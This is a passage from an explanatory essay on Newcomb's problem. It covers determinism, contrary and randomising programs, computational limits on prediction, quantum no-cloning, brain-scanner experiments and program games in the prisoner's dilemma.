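Some people try to end the dispute by denying that the chooser decides anything at the boxes. On one such account, an agent stops making decisions once it passes a "determinism point", after which all its acts are certain and it is part of the environment, like the boxes. The chooser made the real decision when it last thought about this kind of problem before the scan and settled on an answer. One-boxers and two-boxers can then agree that becoming a one-boxer at that time was best, and that there is no advice to give afterwards.

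It is hard to see why determinism should start to matter just before the scan, since reading a brain doesn't make it deterministic. If the chooser's brain and surroundings are deterministic, they already were years earlier, when the chooser first thought about Newcomb's problem. A rule that determinism excludes decisions would mean that the chooser decided nothing then either, and would leave no decisions anywhere. There can still be something to decide when the outcome is certain. A chess program's next move may follow entirely from its code and the position on the board, but the program still has to compare moves to find it.

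According to Neal, Spohn holds that the decision comes before the prediction even if the chooser has never considered the question, because thinking it over only brings out a view they already held without knowing it. Schwarz reports that Spohn also thinks people should commit themselves to one-boxing in case they ever face the problem.

Viger and colleagues argue that a decision is a long process held together by the chooser's psychological coherence. They compare it to a golf swing. The ball has left before the follow-through begins, but a golfer who isn't going to follow through can't hit it properly. An injured golfer might reason that the ball is already in the air, well struck or not, and that the follow-through can only hurt her shoulder. If she acts on this, she will keep hitting bad shots. Similarly, a chooser who plans to take both boxes at the end won't look like a one-boxer to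 the predictor at the start.

Viger and colleagues conclude that a one-boxer who won the million would not have received $1,001,000 if she had taken both boxes, because she would have been a different sort of person at the interview and the million-dollar box would have been empty. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual, because it reasons from a different act now to a different past. Lewis holds the past constant, so he concludes that she would have received $1,001,000. Viger and colleagues limit their claim to predictors whose success is no accident, and they would take both boxes if the predictor had just been lucky.

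The golf analogy fits a complete reading well, since no program can win the million and then take both boxes. It fits the standard story less well, because a golfer decides on the whole swing before she hits the ball, while Nozick's chooser may not hear about the game until after the prediction. Coherence doesn't obviously favour taking one box either, since someone who has always defended two-boxing is coherent when she takes both. Neal agrees with Viger and colleagues that the choice and the prediction have a common cause, but he recommends taking two boxes because the choice doesn't affect that cause.

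Neal also objects that both Spohn's view and theirs go against common sense, since people can reconsider an opinion and reach a quite different one. People can do this, but a complete reading already includes the reconsidering, which is why Cara's change of mind didn't win her the million.

That answer doesn't prove Spohn right. The predictor worked out Cara's decision on Friday, but she still didn't make it until Saturday. Her policy had an entry for this situation before she thought about it, but that doesn't mean she already held an opinion about it.

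Suppose that after the prediction, the chooser phones two friends the predictor hasn't read, a one-boxer and a two-boxer, and promises to do whatever they agree on. Both friends say to take both boxes, because their advice has no connection with what is in the opaque box.

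## Programs built to defeat the predictor

The predictor doesn't have the two friends' input, so phoning them breaks the second of the four conditions in the hidden-branch argument. A programmer can also break the conditions on purpose, for instance by having the program react to the prediction or toss a coin. Some of these methods make the predictor wrong, but few of them earn the program more money.

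### A program that can see the million

Suppose both boxes are transparent, so the program sees whether the million is there before it chooses. The predictor still tries to put the million in if the program will take one box and to leave it out if the program will take both. The programmer submits this:

1. If the million is there, take both boxes.
2. If it isn't, take only the empty box.

If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it puts the million in the box, and the program sees the money and takes both boxes. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, and the program takes only that box. Neither forecast can be correct, even though the predictor has the complete code and unlimited computing time.

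The second condition fails because the program's input now includes the contents of the box, which the predictor can't know until it has settled on a prediction.

The reverse program takes one box if it sees the million and both if it doesn't. Either forecast about this program will come true, so the predictor can't use accuracy to decide whether to put the million in.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that the contrary program also conflicts with the bare statement that the predictor is right 99% of the time. The philosopher Christopher Meacham had avoided this conflict by stipulating that agents don't follow such policies, which keeps the puzzle consistent but rules out a two-line program that anybody could write.

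MacDermott and colleagues use a different rule, proposed in an earlier book on the problem. The predictor checks only what the program would do if it saw a full box. It puts in the million if the program would take one box and leaves it out otherwise. Every deterministic program that finishes gives a definite answer, because the predictor supplies the input itself.

The choice of question matters. A predictor could equally well ask what the program would do if it saw an empty box, and the payoffs would be different:

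| Policy | Plain forecasts that would come true | Payoff if the predictor asks about a full box | Payoff if the predictor asks about an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | "One box" | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always both boxes | "Both boxes" | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty | Either | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | Neither | $0 | $1,001,000 |

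In the last column, the contrary program gets both the million and the $1,000. The predictor sees that the program would take one box if the box were empty, so it fills the box, and the program then takes both. The predictor can avoid this mistake by asking what the program would do if the box were full. If the predictor then puts the million in, the program receives exactly the input that the predictor evaluated and takes one box as expected. If the predictor leaves the million out, the program receives an input that the predictor may never have evaluated, but the program can get at most $1,000.

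### What to do on seeing the million

CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes when the million is in plain view, for the same reasons they recommend not paying the driver once Parfit's hitchhiker is in town. Schwarz thinks this is correct, although he accepts that almost everyone who takes one box will end up much richer.

MacDermott and colleagues calculate how much richer for a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Someone who would take both boxes on seeing the million finds it there 1% of the time:

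0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

Someone who would take one box on seeing the million, and both on seeing an empty box, averages:

0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

A follower of CDT or EDT who could bind themselves to the second policy before the prediction would therefore do so. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory "updateless" if its followers choose a whole policy in this way and don't revise their calculation after seeing the boxes. They show that updateless versions of CDT and EDT recommend taking one box here, as FDT does. This result doesn't require FDT's unusual view of what depends on what.

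If the predictor makes no mistakes, a program that would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it in the real game. It might see the million in the predictor's simulation, because the predictor has to show it a full box to find out how it responds. A program that sees the million and is about to take both boxes could therefore work out that it must be in the simulation, and that taking both will cost the real program the million. This is an unusually strong form of the simulation argument for one-boxing because the program doesn't need to estimate any probabilities, but the program must be sure that the predictor is perfect and runs simulations.

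### Can anyone predict a person who is determined to be unpredictable?

Philosophers were arguing about contrary choosers before Nozick published his essay. Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considers someone who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any other difference between the options. He claims that no predictor could reliably forecast this person's choice, even in a deterministic world. His proof makes two further assumptions, which are that the chooser knows all the information the predictor is using and can work out its consequences before the deadline. It goes as follows:

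1. Suppose the predictor's information implies that the chooser will pick a certain option, and that this is correct.
2. The chooser has the same information, so they can work out the same prediction.
3. They then pick something else.
4. The prediction was therefore wrong, which contradicts step 1.

The predictor's information must either contain an error or imply nothing definite about the choice. Scriven calls the prediction "unmakable," even in secret, because this chooser doesn't need to be told what it is. He is answering an objection a psychologist might raise, that everyone knows a forecast can fail if you announce it to the subject.

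He also offers a way to test whether someone can defy any forecast. A predictor announces whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven turns it the other way. The predictor may only be guessing, but each guess has a 50% chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is less than one in a thousand.

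Knowing that the chooser is contrary doesn't help the predictor. If the predictor makes a forecast and then reverses it, the chooser can follow that step too and defy the reversed forecast. A third person could predict the whole exchange, so long as the chooser didn't know what that person knew or didn't mind proving them right. Scriven also admits an exception for choosers who are mistaken about the predictor's information. For example, if a chooser wrongly thinks that the predictor hasn't noticed their contrariness, the predictor may be able to work out which forecast they will try to defy.

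Jenann Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) replaces the person with a box that has a red light and a green light. Someone types in a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. A beginner could build it. The box is deterministic, and anyone who sees the prediction typed in can tell which light will flash.

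Only the person who has to give the box a prediction faces this difficulty. To work out what the box will do, they need to know its input, which is the prediction they are trying to make. A faster computer doesn't help, because any method of working out the answer requires already having the prediction. The difficulty would disappear if they could write the prediction down and keep it from the box.

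Rummens and Cuypers distinguish a predictor that is part of the world it predicts from an observer outside that world, whose forecasts can't influence anything in it. Newcomb's predictor is part of the world, because its forecast determines whether it puts a million dollars in a box. A transparent box would show the chooser the forecast before the choice, but an opaque box hides it until afterward, so a contrary program would have to find out the forecast in some other way.

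### Calculating the forecast

A program facing an opaque box could try to calculate the forecast. Suppose it has a copy of the predictor's code and runs these lines:

1. Run the predictor's code to find out what it forecast about this program.
2. If it forecast one-boxing, take both boxes.
3. If it forecast two-boxing, take only the opaque box.

If the predictor works by simulation, it starts running this program, which starts running the predictor, which starts running the program, and so on. Neither calculation finishes unless something interrupts it.

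In 1966, David Lewis (who later defended two-boxing) and Richardson answered Scriven in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* by examining how much calculation his argument requires. They call the contrary chooser the "avoider". Scriven needs a predictor that can do enough calculation to finish its forecast, since otherwise its failure only shows that it was too weak. He also needs an avoider that can do enough to duplicate the forecast. But how much each needs depends on how much the other does, and Scriven assumed that both could have enough at once.

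The predictor and the avoider can't both simulate each other's whole program and then do anything more. A program that does this takes more steps than the program it simulates, so each would have to take more steps than the other, which is impossible.

Suppose the predictor can take 10 billion steps and the program only 1 billion. The program runs out of steps before it finishes line 1, then does whatever its code specifies for that case. The predictor has enough steps to follow all of this, so it forecasts correctly. If the limits are swapped, the predictor runs out of steps without an answer, and the third of the four conditions fails.

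For any predictor there could be a program that it can't predict, and for any program there could be a predictor that can predict it. Scriven wanted to show the stronger claim that some chooser could defeat every possible predictor. Lewis and Richardson consider rescuing his argument with an avoider that may calculate for as long as it needs to. But if an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor, and then neither would ever finish calculating. They are willing to grant an avoider any limit, however high, but deny that it could have none, so a predictor with a higher limit could always exist.

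Lewis and Richardson have the stronger argument. Scriven compares his result to Gödel's theorem, which shows that certain mathematical systems always leave some formula unprovable, however much anyone strengthens them. The comparison supports the weaker claim that every predictor fails on some choosers. It doesn't show that any single chooser can defeat all predictors, and a chooser in Newcomb's problem faces only one predictor.

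The contrary program also has little to gain from defying the predictor. Suppose it has more computing time than the predictor, and the predictor leaves the box empty when it runs out of time. The program computes that the box is empty, and its third line then makes it take only that box, so it defies the predictor but earns $0.

A programmer who cares about money would change line 3 to "take both boxes", which raises the payoff to $1,000. The program then takes both boxes whatever the forecast is, so it gains nothing from being able to calculate the forecast. The predictor can see from lines 2 and 3 that the program will take both boxes, without running line 1. The program would get $1,001,000 only from a predictor that filled the box by default.

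### When the agent is cleverer than the predictor

Extra computing power can make an agent poorer. Suppose the predictor has one minute to make its forecast, and the agent has an hour to choose and a copy of the predictor's code. The agent runs the code, learns the forecast, and treats it as fixed. Whatever the forecast was, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.

An agent that runs the predictor's code to learn the forecast, and then treats the forecast as fixed, will take both boxes. The predictor can work this out in a few steps, although it has only a minute and can't simulate the agent's hour of thinking. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to run the predictor's code might have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

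Users of the forum LessWrong have discussed this problem since 2011, and the forum's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists their posts. All four conditions hold here, because the predictor's short argument gives the right answer in time. The problem is difficult for theories such as FDT that are supposed to win the million. An FDT agent considers what the forecast would be if its output were "one box". But once it has separately calculated the forecast, it has a proof that the box is empty, and it is no longer clear why it should suppose that the contents depend on its output.

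*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses a version in which both sides reason by formal proof. The agent proves that it will get $0 if it takes one box, but doesn't prove that it will get $1,000,000 if it does. One could argue that this agent is right to take both boxes, because it doesn't know that the predictor's proof system is consistent (free of contradictions). As far as the agent can tell, the predictor may have "proved" something false about it and left the box empty even if the agent takes only one. That is a fair defence of taking both boxes, but it is still worrying that the agent finds only the proof that counts against taking one.

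The agent could avoid the trap by choosing before it has calculated the forecast. It might spend a few seconds noticing that the predictor rewards one-boxers, settle on one box, and leave the other 59 minutes unused. The predictor can then follow those few seconds of reasoning within its minute and confirm that the agent will take one box. Alternatively, the agent could calculate the forecast but have a firm rule against acting on it. Either way, it needs a principle for deciding which of its own conclusions to ignore. A principle that works for Newcomb's problem could easily do harm elsewhere, such as in chess, where it is nearly always better to finish the calculation.

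### What the halting problem rules out

A more sweeping objection is that code-reading prediction is mathematically impossible. In 1936, Turing proved that no single method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem. The proof uses a contrary program:

1. Suppose there is a program H that always answers this question correctly.
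2. Write a second program, D, that takes the code of any program and asks H whether that program stops when its input is its own code. If H answers "it stops", D runs forever. If H answers "it runs forever", D stops.
3. Give D its own code. If H answers that D stops, D runs forever, and if H answers that D runs forever, D stops.
4. H is wrong about D, so there can't be a program that is always right.

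Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from stopping to almost any question about a program's behaviour, as opposed to how its code is written. No single method can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

"Does it take one box on input x?" is a question of this kind, and no method can always answer it. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q and then takes one box if Q finishes. If Q never finishes, the new program never chooses. Anybody who could always tell whether such programs take one box could therefore solve the halting problem.

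Both theorems are about a single method that works for all programs, including those that never finish. They don't imply that any particular program is unpredictable, and you can still work out what the three-line program will do with $1,000 on show.

In a real game the chooser also has a deadline, such as an hour. If the rules count a program that hasn't chosen by then as taking both boxes, the predictor can predict the choice by running the program for an hour's worth of steps.

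This works even for programs that seem designed to be impossible to predict. Suppose Q searches for a counterexample to an unsettled mathematical conjecture, and the program takes one box if Q finds one. The predictor may not know whether a counterexample exists, but it only needs to know whether Q finds one within the hour. A computer twice as fast can run the same search in half an hour.

Even with a deadline, the predictor needs a faster computer than the program's. If a predictor takes a minute, no matter how cleverly it reasons, a program with slightly more than a minute on the same machine can run the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts. A predictor can be right about every program that chooses within an hour, but only if it can do more calculation than those programs can. Rice's theorem and the halting problem are often a distraction here, because the outcome depends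 on how much computing time each side has.

### Tossing a coin

A program that chooses at random doesn't need to outrun the predictor. Unless the predictor knows the random bits in advance, the second condition fails again.

The predictor can still read q, the probability that the program takes one box, from the code. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, notes that a program's decision to flip a coin can be deterministic even though the result of the flip isn't. The program must also act on the result. If a follower of CDT flips a coin to decide and it lands on taking one box, they will see that they could get another $1,000 by taking both. Someone who reasons like that takes both boxes however the coin lands, so their q is 0.

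What a randomising program earns depends on what the predictor does with q. Here are three possible rules.

**The predictor fills the box whenever q is above 1/2.** This is the natural rule for a predictor that backs the likelier choice. As long as q is above 1/2, the million is certain to be there, and the program gets the extra $1,000 whenever it takes both boxes. On average it earns:

1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000

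The program should therefore set q only just above 1/2, which gains it almost $500. No value is best, because any q above 1/2 can be lowered slightly and still be above 1/2. At q = 0.51, the predictor is wrong 49% of the time, and the program gets $1,001,000 each time.

**The predictor fills the box with probability q, independently of the program's own draw.** A predictor that simulates the program once, with fresh random bits, follows this rule automatically. The program then earns on average:

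q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000 + 999,000 × q

The expected payoff is highest at q = 1, so the program should always take one box. Each percentage point below that lowers the expected payoff by $9,990. A program that randomizes sometimes gets $1,001,000, but it is equally likely to take only an empty box and get $0.

**The predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises.** Nozick included this rule in a note to his 1969 essay. It covers people who consciously flip a coin, and also people who let the choice depend on whether the next thing they see is blue. If q is anything other than 0 or 1, the program's average is only:

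(1 − q) × 1,000

That is less than the $1,000 it could have by always taking both boxes.

The table gives the average payoffs for a few values of q:

| q | Filled if q is above 1/2 | Filled with probability q | Empty for randomisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.99 | $1,000,010 | $990,010 | $10 |
| 0.51 | $1,000,490 | $510,490 | $490 |
| 0.49 | $510 | $490,510 | $510 |
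| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Randomising is profitable only under the first rule, where it adds less than 0.05% to the prize. A predictor that uses the majority result of several simulations, like Neal's, falls between the first and second rules. With three simulations the best gain was eight cents, and with a very large number it would approach $500.

Nozick's rule gets rid of the coin-tossers, but Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* objects that it makes the payoff depend on how an agent chooses and not only on what it chooses. Someone who takes one box because a coin landed heads makes the same choice as a firm one-boxer but gets nothing. It is also hard to say who counts as randomising. A chooser who takes both boxes if the next thing they see is blue resembles the three-line program, which takes both if the next thing it reads is more than $100,000. The predictor can forecast either if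 it knows what they will see next.

Arbital's alternative is a predictor that can foresee the coin toss. The second condition and the hidden-branch argument then hold again. With a fair coin, the program averages $500,500, the same as under the second rule at q = 1/2, but it never gets $1,001,000 or $0.

Leslie (1991) describes a chooser who has played against such a predictor twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. Each time, a message in the opaque box from a "Professor Laplace" has correctly stated what he would do. Someone with that record should stop expecting to gain anything from last-minute whims. The record would also be good evidence that somebody else could predict the choices that felt random to him.

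Even if physics is deterministic, the predictor may be unable to foresee every toss. Ismael argues that no predictor inside the universe can collect everything that will affect a later event, because some of the influences won't have reached it yet. Suppose the predictor fills the box on Friday, and on Saturday the chooser points a telescope at a flickering star and lets its brightness decide. On Friday, the light that will settle the choice is still a day's travel from Earth. Nothing goes faster than light, so no report of the star's brightness could reach the predictor in time. The predictor would have to estimate q and use one of the three rules instead.

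## Whether a brain could be read well enough

The chooser with the telescope escapes prediction by basing the choice on something far away. Taking the telescope away prevents this, but the predictor still has to read the chooser's brain. Nobody knows whether a machine could do that completely without harming the chooser.

A complete reading of a computer program is just a copy of its bits. A chip stores each bit as a voltage, and small variations in the voltage make no difference to what the program does, so the predictor can ignore them. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asks whether the brain has a similar "clean digital abstraction layer". This would be a set of large-scale features that meets three conditions:

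1. It contains everything relevant to memory and thought.
2. It changes over time as an ordinary digital computation does.
3. Microscopic events affect it only as random noise with known probabilities.

A predictor could scan such a layer once and then predict the chooser's response to any input, or at least the probability of each response. If the brain has no such layer, the scan may have to go down to single molecules, which could damage the brain. Neal's rules for the game allow only examinations that do no real harm and don't affect the participant's thinking, except through mundane effects such as boredom. In a 1932 lecture that Aaronson quotes, the physicist Niels Bohr suggested that trying to determine the role of every atom in an animal would kill it.

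### Quantum details that nobody can copy

Aaronson describes one way in which a complete scan could be impossible:

1. Some choices depend on the quantum state of a few particles in the brain. One photon might shift some molecules near a channel in a neuron, which makes the neuron fire, which sets off others.
2. No device can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring the state generally disturbs it.
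3. The predictor can't work out the state from the particles' history either.
4. Any scan therefore misses something that affects the choice, or else changes the chooser.

The ban on copying is the no-cloning theorem, and its proof is short. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a mixture of 0 and 1. Let a and b be its amplitudes, the numbers whose squared sizes give the probabilities of finding 0 and 1. Suppose a machine copies 0 correctly and copies 1 correctly. Quantum mechanics is linear, so these two cases fix what the machine does to any mixture:

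- The machine produces: a × (0,0) + b × (1,1)
- Two true copies would be: a² × (0,0) + ab × (0,1) + ab × (1,0) + b² × (1,1)

The machine's two outputs are equivalent to two true copies only if the qubit was simply 0 or 1. For an equal mixture of 0 and 1, the outputs always match when measured, whereas two true copies would differ half the time.

The theorem doesn't cover a state whose preparation the predictor knows, since the predictor could prepare another. If the photons that affect the decision come from a laser in the next room, the predictor can inspect the laser and calculate their state. Aaronson's argument therefore requires particles whose history runs back to the early universe without passing through anything large enough to inspect. He calls the qubits they carry "freebits". One candidate is the cosmic microwave background, radiation released about 380,000 years after the Big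 Bang that still reaches us. He sees two problems with it. The hot early universe might itself count as something a predictor could have inspected, and a person shielded from the radiation in a deep mine would presumably be predictable while there.

Aaronson argues only that known physics and biology are compatible both with a brain that can be copied and with one that can't. He doesn't think the brain is a quantum computer. Scientists could look for some of the missing facts. To make a decision unpredictable, a microscopic event would have to affect it within a reasonable time (ten seconds, say, but not a year) without leaving other large-scale traces that the predictor could measure instead.

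### Are the probabilities enough?

Ordinary quantum randomness rules out a perfect predictor for some choosers. Constructor Theory's *Newcomb’s Paradox* describes an automaton that measures a particle in a mixed state and acts on the result. But Aaronson had already pointed out, in a 2005 reply to a reader, that the predictor only needs the probabilities. If it knows the quantum state of your brain, it can calculate how likely you are to take one box and fill the opaque box with that probability. As with the programs that toss coins, you then do best by always taking one box. He added that the no-cloning theorem might prevent the predictor from learning the state.

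Freebits would block this reply, because a predictor that can't find out their state can't calculate the probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning there is no agreed way to put a number on it. Whether humans will make contact with aliens within 500 years is uncertain in this way, unlike the result of a coin toss.

Newcomb's predictor can tolerate quite a lot of Knightian uncertainty, though. Suppose a scan shows that Dev, who has firmly decided to take one box, will do so with a probability somewhere between 0.97 and 1, depending on details the scan can't reach. If the predictor fills the box, it will be right about at least 97% of people like him. For someone who is still wavering, the range might be 0.1 to 0.9, and the scan would be little help. If Aaronson's conditions hold, no predictor can read everybody, but one could still be nearly always right about people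 with settled views, because a view that a single photon could change would not count as settled.

A predictor could try to avoid copying by using quantum teleportation, which moves an unknown state exactly from one place to another but destroys the original. In principle, the predictor could move the chooser's state into its own machine and watch what happened, but the original chooser could then no longer choose between the boxes.

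### What Wolpert's theorems rule out

Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) proves limits on prediction that would hold under any laws of physics, with or without quantum mechanics or chaos. The limits arise because a predicting device is part of the universe it predicts. Wolpert argues mainly against the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future from complete knowledge of the present.

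Wolpert returned to Laplace in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). Laplace can't correctly answer a certain question about his own answer. Suppose someone asks him at noon, "At one o'clock, will your answer to this question be 'no'?" If he answers "yes", his answer isn't "no", so he is wrong. If he answers "no", his answer is "no", so he is wrong again. A faster computer doesn't help, and the result holds even in a universe with finitely many possible states. Laplace could build a second intellect to answer the question he gets wrong, and a third to decide which of them to consult. But the theorem then applies to Laplace and all his helpers as a single device, so there is a new question that they get wrong together.

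"Will Cara take both boxes on Saturday?" isn't a question of this kind, though it could become one if Cara found out the forecast and defied it, as the contrary program does when the boxes are transparent. Otherwise, Wolpert's theorem allows the predictor to be right about Cara and everyone else who ever plays. Aaronson makes a similar point about all arguments from self-reference. They don't rule out Alice predicting Bob if she has slightly more computing power than Bob and keeps her forecast to herself until he has acted.

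Wolpert also proves that no universe can contain more than one "strong" inference device, his equivalent of a computer that can run any program. Two all-purpose predictors therefore couldn't exist in the same universe. Newcomb's problem needs only one predictor, with a much narrower task, so this result doesn't rule it out.

### What brain scanners have predicted

In the best-known experiment, published by Soon, Brass, Heinze and Haynes in 2008, people lay in a brain scanner and pressed one of two buttons whenever they felt like it. According to Aaronson, the researchers could predict four or more seconds ahead which button a person would press, with around 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

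Sources differ on how early the first signs of the decision appeared. The abstract on the laboratory's page *Volition, intentions and free will* gives up to 10 seconds before the person was aware of it, while a press release on the news service idw gives up to 7 seconds. The difference probably arises because the scanner measures blood flow, which lags a few seconds behind brain activity. *The Psychologist* reports that activity in another area also predicted when people would move, up to five seconds before they consciously decided to.

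A predictor with 60% accuracy is enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices. If it were equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, the expected payoff under EDT would be $600,000 for taking one box and $401,000 for taking both. But two-boxers would find the million 40% of the time, so a hidden branch that takes both boxes would often succeed.

It is also unclear how much the scanner adds. Aaronson once wrote a program that guessed which letter a person would type next, G or H, from the patterns in what they had typed so far. People could type the letters in any order, but the program was right about 70% of the time because people are bad at being random. Soon and colleagues guarded against this by leaving long gaps between presses, and the runs of repeated presses looked like those of independent random choices. Aaronson would still like to see the scanner's predictions compared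 directly with those of a good program that uses only the earlier presses.

A larger problem is that the people in the scanner had no reason to prefer either button. *The “free will” experiment* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010) quotes Haynes as saying that real-life decisions, such as which house to buy or which job to take, are hard to reproduce in a scanner. Someone facing Newcomb's problem may think for an hour and change their mind twice. They may not have thought of the argument that decides their choice until less than ten seconds before they make it.

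### A duel with a computer

In 2008 Haynes and his colleagues said they didn't know whether a person could still reverse a decision that the brain had begun to prepare. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues tested this in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (2015), using what they call a "duel" between people and a computer. The computer used electrodes on the scalp (EEG) to monitor each person's readiness potential, a slow electrical build-up over the brain's movement areas that begins before a voluntary movement.

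In the game that *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes, the player waited about two seconds after a green light came on and could then press a button on the floor with their foot at any time. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light appeared. In the first phase, the red light came on at random. The researchers trained the computer on the recordings from that phase. In the second phase, the computer turned on the red light when it detected that the player was about to move. In the third, the players knew what the computer was doing and tried to outwit it.

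Players could still cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun, but only if the red light came on more than 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started. *Probing for Intentions* reports that another method puts this point of no return at about 130 milliseconds, but warns that that method's signals may disturb people's intentions.

The computer's task was also easier than that of Newcomb's predictor. It predicted, imperfectly, whether and when someone would press a single button, but never which of two things they would do. The task therefore had no 50% chance level, so the random red lights of the first phase served as the baseline.

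In *Suppress Me if You Can*, Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could learto suppress their readiness potential. They showed participants its size after each movement and asked them to find a way to make it smaller, but found no evidence that anyone could. A chooser therefore probably can't beat an EEG predictor by moving without a readiness potential, but might still beat it by starting one movement and cancelling it. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* warns against letting a computer trigger anything critical based on these signals, because the person then loses the chance to reconsider. That warning would seem to apply to a predictor deciding whether to put a million dollars in a box.

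### Less than half a second

Neal reports that in 2013 the philosopher Peter Slezak suggested using EEG signals to build a real Newcomb predictor. EEG can detect some decisions 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of making them, so a machine could fill the opaque box or leave it empty in that interval.

Neal calls it "ridiculous" to allow less than half a second between prediction and choice. His participants can think for as long as they like after the predictor fills the boxes, using pencil and paper if they want. In Slezak's version, nearly all the thinking happens before the prediction. CDT then recommends taking one box too, as it does when a programmer submits code before the predictor reads it, so the puzzle mostly disappears.

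The chooser might still change their mind very quickly. If people become aware of a decision by the time they start to move, Slezak's machine would fix its prediction at least 350 milliseconds before the movement. People can cancel a movement until about 200 milliseconds before it starts, so the chooser would have at least 150 milliseconds to cancel a reach for one box, which would test their reflexes more than their reasoning.

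Scanning earlier gives the chooser time to think, but the decision may not exist yet. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, argued that this is a problem for any ordinary causal account of the predictor. The decision might depart from an earlier brain state, while the state that constitutes the decision comes too late to cause the prediction. Slezak concluded that Newcomb's problem is a paradox with no right answer.

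The argument overlooks a predictor that calculates Cara's decision before it starts to form. Astronomers can predict an eclipse from the Moon's current position, and Cara's change of mind is predictable in the same way. The experiments so far have mostly detected decisions that were already forming, which is easier. To calculate Cara's decision, the predictor needs a far more detailed scan and knowledge of everything that will happen to her between Friday and Saturday.

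### What lies outside the scan

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the chooser who phones two friends, Omega scans the chooser perfectly but cannot scan the surroundings. It therefore fills the box according to what the chooser would do without calling anyone. The friends again recommend both boxes, and the chooser takes both. A chooser who would have taken one box without calling leaves with $1,001,000, and one who would have taken both leaves with $1,000.

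The brain scan correctly showed what the chooser would do after hearing either piece of advice, but Omega didn't know which one the friends would give.

A more cautious Omega could leave the box empty for anyone whose scan shows that they will let somebody else decide. Phoning would then cost a one-boxer $999,000. Omega might also guess the advice without scanning the friends, by following the same argument they did. The advice would then no longer be independent of the forecast, and the friends' argument for agreeing would fail.

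Otherwise Omega has to scan the friends too, along with anything that might influence them, such as a book one of them is reading or a colleague who walks in during the call. Aaronson accepted in 2005 that the predictor may have to simulate the chooser's whole environment, or at least every part that could affect the choice.

At the extreme, Omega announces that it has scanned every person on Earth, everything anyone has written, and every particle in the observable universe. It knows whom the chooser will call, what they will say, and whether the chooser will agree. Phoning friends no longer helps the chooser escape the forecast, which already accounts for the call. One friend again recommends taking one box and the other recommends taking two, as they would in the original problem.

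Physics doesn't allow a predictor quite like that. On Friday, the light from the flickering star hasn't yet reached Omega. Since Omega is part of the universe, Wolpert's theorem also guarantees that it will get some question about its own answers wrong. Neither limit has to affect its prediction about the boxes, as long as the chooser's decision doesn't depend on the star's light.

Isolating the chooser from the outside world would be easier than scanning that world. Constructor Theory describes an automaton sealed inside a large box with the two small ones, so nothing new can reach it while it deliberates. The predictor could put a human chooser in a quiet room with no phone or window, and would then need to read only the chooser and the room. If the room were at the bottom of a mine, it would also keep out the cosmic background radiation, and any unpredictable quantum events would have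 to come from particles already inside.

The faster such tiny differences grow into different thoughts, the closer to the choice the predictor would have to make its scan. Aaronson lists the speed of this growth among the open questions. If it takes a day, a scan an hour before the choice would be reliable and still leave time for deliberation. If it takes ten seconds, the predictor may have to scan the chooser partway through deliberating.

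## Programs that read each other, fully or in part

The predictor in Newcomb's problem follows a fixed rule and has nothing to gain. Suppose instead that the predictor is a second player with money at stake, and that each player can read the other's code.

Eva and Farid each write a program to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each program receives the text of the other, then cooperates or defects. Game theorists call this a program game. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example of constrained and straightforward maximisers:

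| | Farid's program cooperates | Farid's program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Eva's program cooperates | $200 each | Eva $0, Farid $300 |
| Eva's program defects | Eva $300, Farid $0 | $100 each |

Eva gets $100 more if her program defects, whatever Farid's does, and $200 more if his cooperates. Her position is therefore a small Newcomb's problem, with $100 in the transparent box and $200 in the opaque box if Farid's program cooperates. Farid is in the same position, with Eva's program as his predictor. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) also call the game with exchanged code analogous to Newcomb's problem.

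If the players chose acts instead of programs, the only Nash equilibrium would be for both to defect. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices such that neither player could do better by changing only their own. Similarly, in a program equilibrium, neither owner could earn more by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. Two programs that always defect are a program equilibrium, but so are some pairs that cooperate.

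A follower of CDT can also accept those pairs, because Eva submits her program before Farid's program reads it, like someone who submits code before Newcomb's predictor arrives.

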